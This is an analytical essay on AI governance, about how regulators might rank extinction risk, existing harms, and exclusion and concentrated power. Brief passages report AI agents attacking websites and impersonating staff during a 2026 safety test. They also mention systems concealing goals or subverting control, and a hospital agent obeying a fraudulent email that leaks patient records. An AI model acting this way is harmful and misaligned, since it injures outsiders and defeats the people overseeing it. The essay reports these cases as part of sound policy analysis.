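AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group that investigates automated decisions, published the fullest recent statement of this case in September 2025. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously and are open to forecasting. They object to letting artificial general intelligence (AGI), hypothetical AI with general cognitive abilities, dominate the debate while existing systems need governing. Much of their criticism concerns longtermism, which they define as the view that the far-future effects of our actions should dominate our decisions.

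They first accuse many leading supporters of AI of technological determinism, the assumption that a technology will arrive whatever people choose. Once officials assume that AGI is coming, they ask how to align it with human values and stop asking which AI systems, if any, people want. This is a fair complaint about company leaders who present AGI as a scheduled engineering project. It doesn't apply to Barnett and Scher, who fear extinction and so want governments to be able to halt development.

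Loi and colleagues argue that calculating the expected harm from AGI gives a false sense of precision about probability. They say the formula works best with observable frequencies, and that filling it with experts' personal judgements hides how little anyone knows. If the formula also counts a virtually infinite number of future people, even a 1% chance of extinction outweighs anything that affects only the present.

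The point about future people is correct, but it applies only to analyses that count them, and Jones's baseline does not. The point about expert judgement applies more widely, because any ranking by expected deaths needs a probability of extinction.

Estimates of existing harm can be imprecise too. The upper estimate of harmful chatbot conversations in 2025 was 11 times the lower one. But a regulator with access to chatbot companies' records could narrow that range within months, whereas no existing records could narrow estimates of extinction risk in the same way.

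Loi and colleagues also suspect that calculation favours dangers with short causal chains, because these are easier to model, though they concede that this needs empirical research. They describe a longer chain in which human rights violations erode democracy, weakened democracies fail to coordinate, and the world then cannot deal with threats to its existence. They consider this as plausible a route to the collapse of civilisation as misaligned AI. They have no data for that comparison, so they are relying on the kind of probability estimate they criticise. Still, a regulator who models only short causal chains will underestimate the danger from long ones.

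Their other main charge is that a government that puts human extinction first creates an "illusion of neutrality". It seems to take no side because almost everyone opposes extinction, but a calculation in deaths leaves out other harms. When a regulator compares 800,000 expected deaths from extinction with 10,000 lives that it could certainly save, Dillon's arrest counts for nothing, although nobody decided that it should. Economists might respond by putting a price on wrongful arrests, but Loi and colleagues reject that approach because they do not think moral worth is a quantity that can be added up and set against present duties.

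### What rights rule out

Loi and colleagues offer an argument from rights rather than a better calculation. In a note, they cite the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) for the idea that rights can work as side-constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, however good the goal is. If a government may not jail an innocent man to reduce crime, it may not jail him to reduce a small chance of extinction either. The exact size of that chance makes no difference, so the argument avoids the problem of a ranking that depends on one unknowable number.

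The argument from side-constraints, which are rules about what a government must not do, works best when the government itself does the harm. If police arrest people because of false matches, they must stop, and they can do so without taking engineers away from safety testing. But most prioritisation means deciding what to do with too few staff, which such rules don't settle. A government that works on something else while a private lender discriminates has not itself discriminated. It may have a duty to protect the applicant, but it also has a duty to protect people from AI that might kill them, and both duties need the same staff.

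Defenders of the rights argument can answer that the lender has already wronged the applicant, who is owed a remedy, while nobody has yet wronged the possible victims of a future system. This difference justifies keeping at least enough investigators and appeal officers to deal with violations, however the expected harms compare. The rights argument is much less help in deciding how a regulator should spend the rest of its budget, because people who might die in a catastrophe also have rights.

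### Using the laws that exist

In November 2023, the AI Now Institute and other civil society participants at the Bletchley summit signed a statement on regulation. The signatories wanted governments to begin with "real enforcement of existing laws that already apply", and to add new rules where needed. They wanted those rules to include independent testing, legal liability and stronger powers to impose sanctions. They cited a decade of evidence on discrimination, lapses in security and privacy, threats to competition, and harms to public information. They did not ask governments to ignore future risks, and one signatory was the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks.

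A regulator that already has powers over fraud or discrimination can open a case without waiting for parliament to pass a new law. New AI rules may take years and can be delayed further, as the EU's duties for high-risk systems have been. But a regulator that starts with existing law will first address the harms that earlier legislators recognised, and these may not be the worst.

American securities law, for example, requires companies to disclose material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to the companies' filings from before and after each one. Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and successful attacks, but for only 2% of harms to society as a whole, such as damage to public information or democratic processes. In one incident, changes to Google's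 search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish outlets by 60–80%, and the filings of Google's parent company mentioned no risk of that type. The law protects investors, so enforcing it more strictly would do little for those outlets.

The signatories also believed that enforcement prepares governments for later dangers. They wrote that society would be underprepared for future problems without the institutions and powers to address current ones. Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan had asked in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (May 2023) why anyone should trust us to manage future AI if we will not do the hard work of managing the AI we have.

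Enforcing rules against existing harms is a good way to build the general skills a regulator would need to supervise more dangerous systems. Officials who have forced a company to hand over its logs, hired outside testers and defended a fine in court know how companies resist. But the regulator still has to hire specialists for some dangers before it has any cases about them, because an inspector who has spent five years on biased hiring software has not learned how to tell whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

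### Who gains from hypothetical systems

Loi and colleagues argue that a focus on superintelligence has no near-term downside for AI companies. If AI remains controllable, profits continue, and if it becomes uncontrollable and everyone dies, profits no longer matter. Meanwhile, a company can fund safety research to look responsible and avoid accountability for more immediate harms. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan had gone further in 2023, arguing that the industry leaders who signed the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement were best placed to accumulate wealth and power through AI, and that the rules these leaders proposed would strengthen their position.

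The AlgorithmWatch paper also reports that the foundation Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research. In 2022 the foundation's fellowship programme placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. The placement is evidence of access, but it does not show that Heinrich neglected discrimination or fraud as a result.

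A company's interest in a claim also doesn't make the claim false, and recent calls by company heads for slower development are hard to reconcile with the view that talking about extinction has no downside for them. The argument does support a more modest rule, which the civil society signatories also proposed: research that informs policy should be independent of the industry, and companies should not "assign and mark their own homework". A regulator can follow that rule whichever risks it puts first.

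### When waiting for evidence is too late

Enforcement usually follows harm, but a regulator who acted only on recorded harm would never act to prevent extinction. Few supporters of putting existing harms first propose such a rule. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan accept the precautionary principle, and Loi and colleagues want "robust guardrails for the uncertain future". Records can also include potential harm. The OECD classifies the development and funding of AI-enabled weapons as a hazard because serious harm could plausibly follow, so a regulator could act on such a record before anyone died. But deciding what is plausible again means judging the probability of something that has not happened.

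In a more detailed reply, published in Noema in 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that a superintelligent AI would depend on people for its power, chips and raw materials. Before it could do without us, people would have to automate mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories. Governments could intervene at each of these steps, and also before anyone gave AI control of weapons of mass destruction. They could therefore spend most of their effort on surveillance, disinformation and lost jobs, and give extinction higher priority if any of these steps came near. Richards and colleagues still support some research on extinction, though not as a global priority.

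Checkpoints help only if somebody is watching them and can act in time, so this plan also requires some staff to work on future risks from the start. It also guards only against extinction and not against lesser catastrophes, such as the botnet that Amodei fears, which would not require automated mines.

Events since 2023 have made that gap more serious. That year, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan supposed that most signatories of the extinction statement thought runaway AI was some way off and needed a scientific advance that nobody could anticipate. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. In late October, according to the AI Incident Database, agents in a safety test run by the firm Trajectory Labs tried to exploit the website of the research organisation Epoch AI and impersonated staff. Trajectory identified the agents as publicly available models.

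Neither event comes close to extinction, so neither refutes what the three wrote about it. But both involve AI agents acting against outsiders who had not agreed to take part, which many officials in 2023 could have dismissed as speculation. Supporters of putting existing harms first can reply that such attacks are now existing harms too, and that their priorities change with the evidence. Of the 148 entries that Atherton describes from May to July 2026, 11 already concerned agents, cybersecurity or operational misuse.

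That reply is sound, but it means accepting a delay between the first attack and the day a regulator has people who understand it. If the attack is a fraud or a break-in, the delay costs money, which a court may order someone to repay. A regulator can accept that delay for most of its work and still hire a few specialists in advance for dangers where the first incident might be irreversible.

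## The case for putting exclusion and concentrated power first

A regulator can hire specialists in advance only if any are available. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable AI models, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). People who put exclusion first start from this imbalance. They argue that a government can do little about AI fraud or extinction, whichever it ranks higher, if it cannot build a powerful model, examine one or influence the companies that make them.

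Exclusion can mean that people and countries miss AI's benefits because they lack computing power, data, skills or a seat in negotiations. It can also mean that a few firms or states gain lasting power over everyone else. Either can happen without the other. If every school in a poor country used a free foreign chatbot, the pupils would get some of AI's benefits, but the chatbot's owner would gain power over the schools. A village without electricity would miss those benefits even if many rival firms sold AI.

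### Missing the benefits

Training advanced AI takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and most of those chips are in two countries. In 2025, according to the UN panel, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15% and all other countries had 10% combined. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. China produced more than half as many notable models as the United States with a fifth of the computing power, so skill may make up for some missing chips. However, a count of models does not measure their quality, and the list of clusters may omit some that their owners keep secret.

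More than a billion people, or about one in eight, use conversational AI every week, but adoption is far lower in the global South than in the global North. The panel stresses that access creates no economic value by itself. A firm or clinic also has to train staff, collect data and change how it works. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. The screening saved thousands of patients' sight because a network of clinics already existed to treat them.

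Stauffacher (2026) points out in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, that donated hardware is useless without power, connectivity and engineers, and that about a third of humanity is still offline. He describes countries that lack all of these and so gain little from a project that supplies only one.

Private funding follows a similar pattern, even for AI projects meant to help poor countries. The United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) cites an analysis of 9,000 companies working towards the UN's development goals. Developing countries other than China had 7% of the companies but received 3% of the funding.

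Language also excludes people, because developers build and test their models for only a small fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages. The panel adds that models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English. People who speak those languages get a worse product and weaker protection against unsafe answers, so exclusion can also cause existing harms.

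### How a few could gain lasting power

A company gains power over others by being hard to replace, because customers with no alternative have to accept its prices and terms. At several steps in making advanced AI, one company has at least 80% of the world market: ASML for the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC for making those chips and NVIDIA for designing AI chips. In both cloud computing and selling access to large models, the three biggest suppliers together have more than 60%.

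The supplier, or its home government, can also cut the customer off. Suppose a country runs its tax office and hospital records on one foreign company's model. The company's home government could threaten to stop the service during a trade dispute, and the threat alone might change how the customer country votes on international AI rules. The UN panel calls this the "coercive power of withdrawing compute support".

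Dependence on suppliers can do damage even if none of them wants to exploit it. Stauffacher reports that attacks on large data centres in the Gulf in 2026 disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the fighting.

The evidence that such power would last is weaker. Market shares in 2025 don't show who will be ahead in 2040. The best reason to expect a lasting lead is that developers increasingly need the most advanced models to build the next ones, as the panel notes. If so, the leading firms can use their own models to pull further ahead. But Chinese developers have published several of their leading models for anyone to download, which lets rivals start from close to the front. Anyone who forecasts permanent domination therefore has to explain why such copying would stop.

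### Why begin with exclusion

In *Minding the AI Power Gap* (2023), Gruver-Barr and LaForge argue that the most urgent AI risks are those that worsen inequality and injustice between and within countries. They cite a McKinsey projection that rich nations could gain up to five times as much from AI as developing nations by 2030. They expect the widening gap to feed populism, migration and conflict.

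One argument for acting early is that advantages compound. Suppose one country has five units of computing power and adds 60% a year, while another has one unit and adds 30%. The second country could catch up today by buying four more units. In three years, the leader will have about 20.5 units and the follower 2.2, so the follower would need to buy about 18 more.

But chips get cheaper. If their price falls by a third every year, those 18 units will cost as much as 5.4 units do today, and the follower should have acted earlier. If the price halves every year, they will cost as much as 2.3 units, and the follower saves money by waiting. The argument for early action is stronger for losses that falling prices do not offset, such as engineers who have emigrated, or a tax office that would have to rebuild all its software to change supplier.

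The other argument is that excluded people have no say in how anyone ranks the remaining risks. In its 2024 report *Governing AI for Humanity*, the United Nations High-level Advisory Body on AI looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley Declaration. Seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 belonged to none. The first number means little, because one of the initiatives was a statement by the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, so no other country could belong to all seven. The 118 included 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group, but none of the 29 in the group made up of Western Europe and its allies.

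The Advisory Body linked these absences to gaps in the agenda. Major initiatives had paid relatively little attention to access to computing power, rules for training data, discrimination against marginalised groups and the use of AI in war, all of which were priorities for some regions. A list of risks drawn up by people from a few countries may be wrong about every risk on it, not just about exclusion.

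This is a good reason to widen participation before settling a ranking, and doing so is fairly cheap, since travel and a few more diplomats cost much less than a data centre. But it does not show that exclusion is the worst risk, because a fully representative meeting might decide to address fraud first.

Bringing in excluded governments also does not guarantee that their citizens are heard. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) reports that at a UN meeting on AI in July 2026, the statement by the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. A government that obtains more computing power might use it to watch its own people, which would make power less concentrated among countries but increase that government's power over its citizens.

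### What governments did with the UN's argument

The Advisory Body wrote that managing risk takes more than listing or prioritising risks, and suggested asking who is vulnerable and who should be accountable. It did not rank exclusion first. In its May 2024 poll of 348 experts, 74% were concerned or very concerned about inequality arising from control over AI. The same was true of slightly more experts for damage to public information (78%) and states' use of AI in war (75%), and of fewer than half for AI systems acting autonomously in ways nobody intended.

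The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI argued that AI draws on data and minerals from all over the world, while a handful of states, companies and individuals may take the benefits. It made seven proposals, including a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a network of training centres and a global fund. The fund would pay for shared computing, data sets and testing tools to "put a floor under the AI divide". Its members thought it unrealistic to promise poor countries computing power that even the richest countries and companies struggle to obtain.

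Governments have since adopted the proposals for study and discussion. In 2025 the General Assembly created the 40-member scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, Secretary-General António Guterres named the concentration of AI power as one of the main lessons of the panel's first report. The Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, so many of the 118 countries left out in 2024 now have at least one forum. The EJIL: Talk! post described universal access to AI as the one recurring theme there that could lead to commitments. But the fund, which would cost the most, was still only a proposal in the panel's July report.

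India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 gave more prominence to access to AI. It was the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley and the first in the global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Endorsers of the New Delhi Declaration recognised the importance of making AI resources affordable and accessible to all countries. They also took note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a "voluntary and non-binding" framework, according to the text from India's Ministry of External Affairs. In diplomatic language, taking note of a document is weaker than endorsing it.

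The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 endorsers on 21 February, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* puts the later total at 91. This wide support shows that governments agree access to AI matters, but it is poor evidence of how highly they rank it, because endorsing the declaration did not oblige anyone to give up money or chips.

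UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill told Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that leaders of 135 countries mentioned AI in their General Assembly speeches in September 2026, up from about 50 a year earlier. Gill attributed the Barbados summit on AI safety that followed to concern about AI models hacking into websites. The summit's organisers did not plan to negotiate formal rules. In TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks*, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, warns that inequality will grow if only a few wealthy regions can develop and govern AI, and calls for investment in local infrastructure and training.

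### When safety rules protect the leaders

Governments trying to prevent a catastrophe usually want fewer people to control dangerous AI, which conflicts with the aim of preventing exclusion by giving more people access to it. Under a licensing system, for example, developers need permission to build or sell powerful models. If the required tests cost $10 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on them, while a start-up may spend everything it has. Gruver-Barr and LaForge opposed licensing for this reason.

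Export controls on chips can keep computing power from a hostile army, but they also keep it from universities in the same country. They work best when a few companies make all the advanced chips, because buyers then have no other suppliers. A government that relies on export controls therefore has a reason to want the chip industry to stay concentrated.

The conflict is sharpest over open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, while companies with closed models keep them private and sell access over the internet.

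A health ministry might want an AI assistant for nurses who speak a language most developers ignore. With a closed model, it may have to send patients' data abroad, and the supplier can raise the price or end the service. With an open-weight model, the ministry can keep the data at home and fine-tune the model (train it further on local examples), and the developer cannot take the model back. The ministry still needs chips and electricity to run it, so it still depends on others, but less than it would with a closed model.

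A criminal group can download the same model and fine-tune it to stop refusing harmful requests. The developer cannot see this happening or cut off the group's access. The United Nations panel judges that developers of open-weight models have almost no ability to limit misuse. It says developers of closed models have the most ability, but that even they cannot currently limit misuse enough.

The panel also thinks the global South is disproportionately vulnerable to misuse, because it has fewer defences. Its example is an AI scam in East Africa that uses local languages and mobile payments, which safeguards designed for English speakers might miss. The people who would benefit most from open models may therefore also be the most harmed by them. Open weights would let local engineers build better safeguards for their own users, but scammers could still run the models without those safeguards.

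Whether a developer should publish a model's weights depends on what the model can do. If it mainly translates and summarises, withholding it deprives a health ministry of a very useful tool but barely hinders a determined swindler, who can use other tools. If it can help someone release a dangerous virus, one group could harm people in every country, and nobody could recall the published copies. Gruver-Barr and LaForge wrote in 2023 that AI is "not a weapon of mass destruction; it is software". That reasonably describes most models, but software that can break into a power grid may still be too dangerous to publish.

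Regulators cannot undo a mistaken release of model weights, but they can correct excessive caution later, because a developer can always publish weights it has held back. This favours delaying the release of the most capable models until testers have examined them and defenders have had time to prepare. In the meantime, poorer countries would have only older models, which may be good enough for a clinic, and the leading companies would keep most of their advantage.

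### Stauffacher's bargain

In July 2026, Stauffacher proposed separating the few most dangerous AI systems from the rest. He took the idea from the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on extra standards for banks whose failure would endanger the global financial system and left other banks to national regulators.

For AI, a binding treaty would cover only loss of human control and misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. It would apply to models trained with about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ calculations that had also shown abilities well beyond the previous state of the art. That much computing is ten to a hundred times the level at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk. Countries would cooperate voluntarily on testing methods and incident reports, and each would decide everything else for itself, including data and industrial policy.

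In return, countries would get help adapting open models to their own languages, health services and farms. They could share regional computing centres, and development banks would fund open models as public goods. Stauffacher cites Switzerland's Apertus as an example of such a model, since its makers published its weights, training data and methods. He believes most countries will reject a binding treaty that doesn't offer this help, because the leaders in AI would seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them".

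The bargain resembles the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which paired restrictions on weapons with a promise to share peaceful nuclear technology. Many in the global South think that promise produced too little, so Stauffacher wants real, funded and early access to AI.

Dangerous systems are harder to define than Stauffacher allows. Suppose developers need only a third as much computing each year to achieve the same ability. A model that takes 10²⁶ calculations today would take fewer than 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, far below his threshold. He expects the threshold to become less reliable and wants the UN's scientific panel to review it regularly.

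His requirement that a model be well beyond the previous state of the art could also leave out dangerous models. The first model able to shut down a power grid would meet it, but a rival's model with the same ability a year later might not, even if the rival published the weights for anyone to download. A list of specific dangerous abilities would cover both models, however common those abilities had become.

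The bargain also helps countries that are missing out on AI's benefits more than it helps those that fear lasting domination. It would give countries useful models below the threshold, but the same few companies would still control the systems above it.

### Whether other laws already cover exclusion

One could argue that even if exclusion is serious, an AI regulator should leave it to other agencies. Competition authorities already act against companies that abuse a dominant position, and development agencies already pay for power lines, schools and internet connections. If an AI regulator duplicated their work, it would have fewer people for work nobody else does, such as testing models for hacking ability.

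Proponents reply that both kinds of body leave gaps. Competition law generally punishes companies for abusing dominance, not for having it, so a company can lawfully win 80% of a market by making the best chips. An authority in a small country also has little leverage over a foreign supplier, because the country may need the chips more than the supplier needs the customers. Competition law is also of little use against a foreign government that orders its companies to stop selling.

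Development agencies can widen access to AI, but *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) argues that spreading AI and reducing concentration are different goals. A country's firms may build a data centre at home and still depend on NVIDIA's chips, Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services and OpenAI's models. McNeil warns that if the proposed UN fund relies on technology companies to donate computing time and models, it may deepen the dependence it is supposed to overcome.

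McNeil's argument is convincing about concentrated power but less so about exclusion from AI's benefits. A nurse whose clinic gets a working AI assistant is better off even if it runs on NVIDIA chips, and development agencies know more than AI regulators about financing electricity and training. Stauffacher, too, wants AI to be a core part of development policy rather than left to technology ministries.

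An AI regulator can do most about concentration where its own rules decide who can compete. It can charge small developers lower licence fees, require suppliers to let public bodies move their data elsewhere, and restrict open models only for abilities dangerous enough to justify it. It could do all this and still spend most of its staff time on fraud or safety tests.

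## Covering every risk or choosing a few

People who put extinction, existing harms or exclusion first rarely want governments to ignore the other two, so a regulator that accepts one of these priorities must still decide how many risks to work on at once. Under a comprehensive approach, one law, strategy or body addresses all the recognised groups of risk, though not necessarily with equal effort. Under a selective approach, it addresses a few in depth and leaves the rest to other bodies or later laws, or does not provide for them at all.

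### The case for covering everything

Kurbalija wanted governments to address risks on all three of his horizons, and warned against concentrating on long-term risks simply because they are dramatic and fill the news. He also expected the trade-offs between risks to shift as AI developed, so governments would have to keep reconsidering them.

Kurbalija offers no method for making those trade-offs. His argument shows that governments should look at every risk, which takes much less work than acting on them all.

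The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written mainly by researchers in Beijing with advice from Chinese and foreign experts, comes closer to a method. It covers five areas of risk, from crime to human extinction, but varies the response with the type of harm. It recommends containing frequent, fast-spreading harms quickly, and monitoring slow changes, such as those in jobs and education, over the long term while adjusting to them early. Where the damage could be vast and hard to reverse, it recommends that developers test systems before release and keep a way to shut them down. The remaining risks need only routine oversight.

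This makes it easier to cover every risk, because many would need only a periodic review. But a regulator short of staff might still have to choose between stopping a fraud today and finishing a test before a developer releases a model.

### Causes in common

A stronger reason for breadth is that different harms may have the same causes. Brauner and Chan (2023), who volunteered to help write the extinction statement and collect signatures for it, make this argument in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. One cause they identify is that nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably do what their makers intend. For example, a health system used software to direct care to the patients who needed it most, but the software measured need by the cost of past care. Because less had historically been spent on Black patients, the software discriminated against them. The systems that Bengio and colleagues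 fear would have a similar fault but far more power to do damage.

Brauner and Chan also list competitive pressure and limited accountability as causes. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which then threatened and insulted users. The Dutch tax authority, seeking efficiency, replaced human judgement with AI risk profiles and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, pushing them into poverty. Brauner and Chan think the same pressures could lead companies and armies to hand more and more decisions to systems they have not tested properly.

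The Dutch case fits only part of this account because a tax authority has no competitors. But it shows what happens when officials can act on an automated flag without having to justify it.

Problems with the same cause may also need different remedies. Engineers could fix the health software by choosing a better measure of need, but nobody has a comparable fix for a system clever enough to conceal its goals. Brauner and Chan accept that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction. They are most convincing in showing where the two kinds of work overlap, but a regulator still has to find out how large the overlap is.

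### Small harms that add up

Another argument for breadth is that harms that look minor individually could together cause a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. On the more familiar "decisive" route, a superintelligent system causes the disaster in one abrupt event. On the "accumulative" route, smaller disruptions weaken economies, governments and public trust for years, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

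Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a story, set in 2040, of a catastrophe that no single AI system could have caused. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents, and financial markets, already unstable, collapse. Years of disinformation have left people too divided and distrustful to cooperate, so unrest spreads and governments cannot organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

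Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as Covid-19 showed. Connections spread damage, but they also let an unharmed country send food, engineers or vaccines to a damaged one, and most economies recovered from Covid. To answer the objection fully, Kasirzadeh would also need to explain why recovery would fail everywhere at once.

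Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting effects. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is realistic and gives governments a reason to watch for early warnings and critical thresholds. However, Kasirzadeh leaves setting those thresholds to later research. Until somebody sets them, a regulator cannot tell a dangerous build-up from several unrelated bad years.

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) breaks a similar idea into three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, the harms will interact so that the total is much worse than their sum, and the total will be catastrophic. Suppose a cyberattack on hospitals and a wave of disinformation would each do 10 units of damage alone. If the disinformation has stopped people believing emergency announcements when the attack comes, the two might do 50 units together, rather than the 20 a regulator would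 expect from assessing each harm separately.

Bales claims only that such a crisis is plausible enough to investigate, much as NASA studies how a mission could fail without predicting that it will. He also sets aside most of the ways AI might improve defences. His model therefore gives regulators a reason to study interactions but no probability they could use to rank risks.

AI could also make other disasters more likely without directly causing them. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) use "risk factor" for anything that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe or weakens our ability to respond to one. A war between great powers is the standard example, because it might push countries to use nuclear or biological weapons.

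They trace several such paths from AI that existed when they wrote. Social media recommendation software promotes content that provokes strong emotions. This helps false claims about vaccines spread, so fewer people may cooperate in the next pandemic. An AI arms race between two nuclear states could raise the chance of a first strike. It could also lead developers to neglect safety, making a later, more powerful system more dangerous. They foresee no significant effect on the risks from asteroids or supervolcanoes, except that a divided society would respond badly to any disaster.

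Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe how existing harms could contribute to extinction, but they don't estimate how much risk each path adds. Their work still makes the division between existing harms and extinction less sharp, because an official who limits disinformation may also be reducing the danger from a pandemic.

The accumulative argument can support choosing a few harms that contribute to many others as much as it supports covering every risk. In these accounts, such harms matter more than the rest. Damage to public information makes pandemics, climate change and political deadlock worse, while a biased film recommendation probably causes no further harm. Kasirzadeh agrees that not all social risks have existential implications.

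### Audits, incident reports and retraining

An outside audit can address several risks. The government gives independent auditors a legal right to examine an AI system and its developer's records. The auditors find out what the developer meant the system to do, test what it does and report any difference to a regulator, which can order changes. For the health software, they would compare the care given to equally sick patients and find that Black patients were getting less. For a powerful new model, they might set it hacking tasks on an isolated network and check whether it stops when told to. Brauner and Chan note that audits have already exposed bias in facial recognition, and think they could also catch systems that subvert human control.

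Both audits would use the same legal right of access, secure premises and penalties for obstruction, but they would need different specialists. A regulator saves more by auditing for several risks when a larger share of the cost goes to access rather than to the tests.

Agencies can share more of the cost of incident reporting, because several of them can use the same report. Suppose a hospital's AI agent follows instructions in a fraudulent email and sends patients' records to a stranger. The privacy regulator would learn of a data breach from the report, the police would learn of a fraud, and safety testers would learn that the agent follows instructions from people it should not trust.

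The World Internet Conference likewise says that a single incident often involves several areas of risk. But its researchers examined public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. One possible reason is that no single agency is responsible for a system that would help them all, so each waits for another to pay for it.

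Retraining workers who lose their jobs to AI, by contrast, addresses mainly one risk. It can help a translator find other work, but it does not help a man arrested after a false facial recognition match or protect a power grid. It also requires officials to guess which workers will need it. Just Security's *Weighing the Risks* points out that a plan to retrain truck drivers is of little use if AI replaces artists first.

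A regulator should not prefer audits merely because they address more risks. If three risks are equally large, an audit that cuts each by 2% does less good than a retraining programme that cuts one by 10%.

Some measures against one risk may increase another. Breaking a dominant AI developer into two companies would give its customers an alternative, but the two would compete, and each might shorten its safety tests to release a model first. Somebody has to look at both risks to notice this conflict, even if only one agency acts.

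### The case for choosing a few

No regulator could act on every AI risk that researchers have described. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a paper on AI policy in Africa, reports that the MIT AI Risk Repository lists more than 1,700 risks drawn from 74 existing frameworks. Many of these must overlap, and MIT's researchers sort them into 24 categories, but a regulator with 100 staff would still have only about four people for each category. Four people assigned to cyberattacks could hardly test new models for hacking ability, inspect companies and defend a decision in court.

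Supporters of selection also fear that a long list hides inaction. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined how 684 American federal documents on AI, some enacted and some only proposed, treated those 24 categories. Coverage counted as good if a document explicitly described measures against the risk, which usually took at least a paragraph. Every category received good coverage in fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it. Security weaknesses in AI systems appeared in 332 documents and received good coverage in 73. Concentrated power and unfair sharing of benefits appeared in 21 documents and received good coverage in one.

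Hung and colleagues suggest that this may be "symbolic governance", in which officials acknowledge a risk without writing anything enforceable. They also say officials may have had more innocent reasons: they kept the text short to stay flexible, or knew that a general law already covered the problem. The study mostly leaves out general laws. A language model classified the documents, after the researchers tested several models against human experts on just six texts.

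The study is good evidence that mentioning a risk takes little effort, but weaker evidence that governments write better rules when they choose fewer risks. Few documents mentioned concentrated power, and even those gave almost no detail, so a risk that appears in fewer documents is not always covered in more depth. A better test would compare documents that address two or three risks with those that address twenty.

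Choosing a few risks also makes it easier to hold a regulator responsible. If a law gives an agency two tasks, parliament can ask each year whether it has done them, whereas an agency with forty tasks can point to the ones that went well. Hung and colleagues describe cybersecurity documents that call for departments to coordinate without specifying what each should do, so each can later blame the others.

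A narrow bill may also pass more easily, because it gives opponents fewer things to object to. Hung and colleagues think lawmakers may avoid questions about who gains and who loses from AI because so many groups would have to agree. A bill that leaves out inequality might pass where a broader one would fail. But narrow bills can still take a long time. A US act to train federal purchasing staff in AI took 445 days from proposal to enactment, and a flood-forecasting act that mentions AI as a possible research topic took 664 days.

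The main danger of choosing a few risks is that the postponed ones are never addressed. That danger is smaller when the choice is explicit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* limits its chapter on risks to those that general-purpose AI poses at the frontier of its abilities. It states that the chapter is "not an exhaustive survey" and that including a risk does not mean it is likely or severe. The World Internet Conference's report openly leaves out military AI. Readers of either report can look elsewhere for what is missing. But if a regulator drops a risk without saying so, people who rely on that regulator may think somebody is handling it.

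### A regulator with 100 staff

A small model with invented numbers shows when each approach does better. A regulator has 100 staff and faces three risks, which it weights 3, 2 and 1 according to their importance. The benefit from working on each risk is

benefit = weight × √staff

The square root represents diminishing returns. Four times as many staff do only twice as much good, because the first few people take the most useful cases.

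If all 100 staff work on the top risk, the benefit is 3 × 10, or 30. Moving one person to the second risk loses about 0.15 and gains 2. An equal split of 33⅓ staff for each risk yields 34.6. The total is highest when one more person would add the same benefit on any of the three risks, which happens when staff numbers are in proportion to the squares of the weights, 9 to 4 to 1. That puts about 64 people on the top risk, 29 on the second and 7 on the third, for a total benefit of 37.4.

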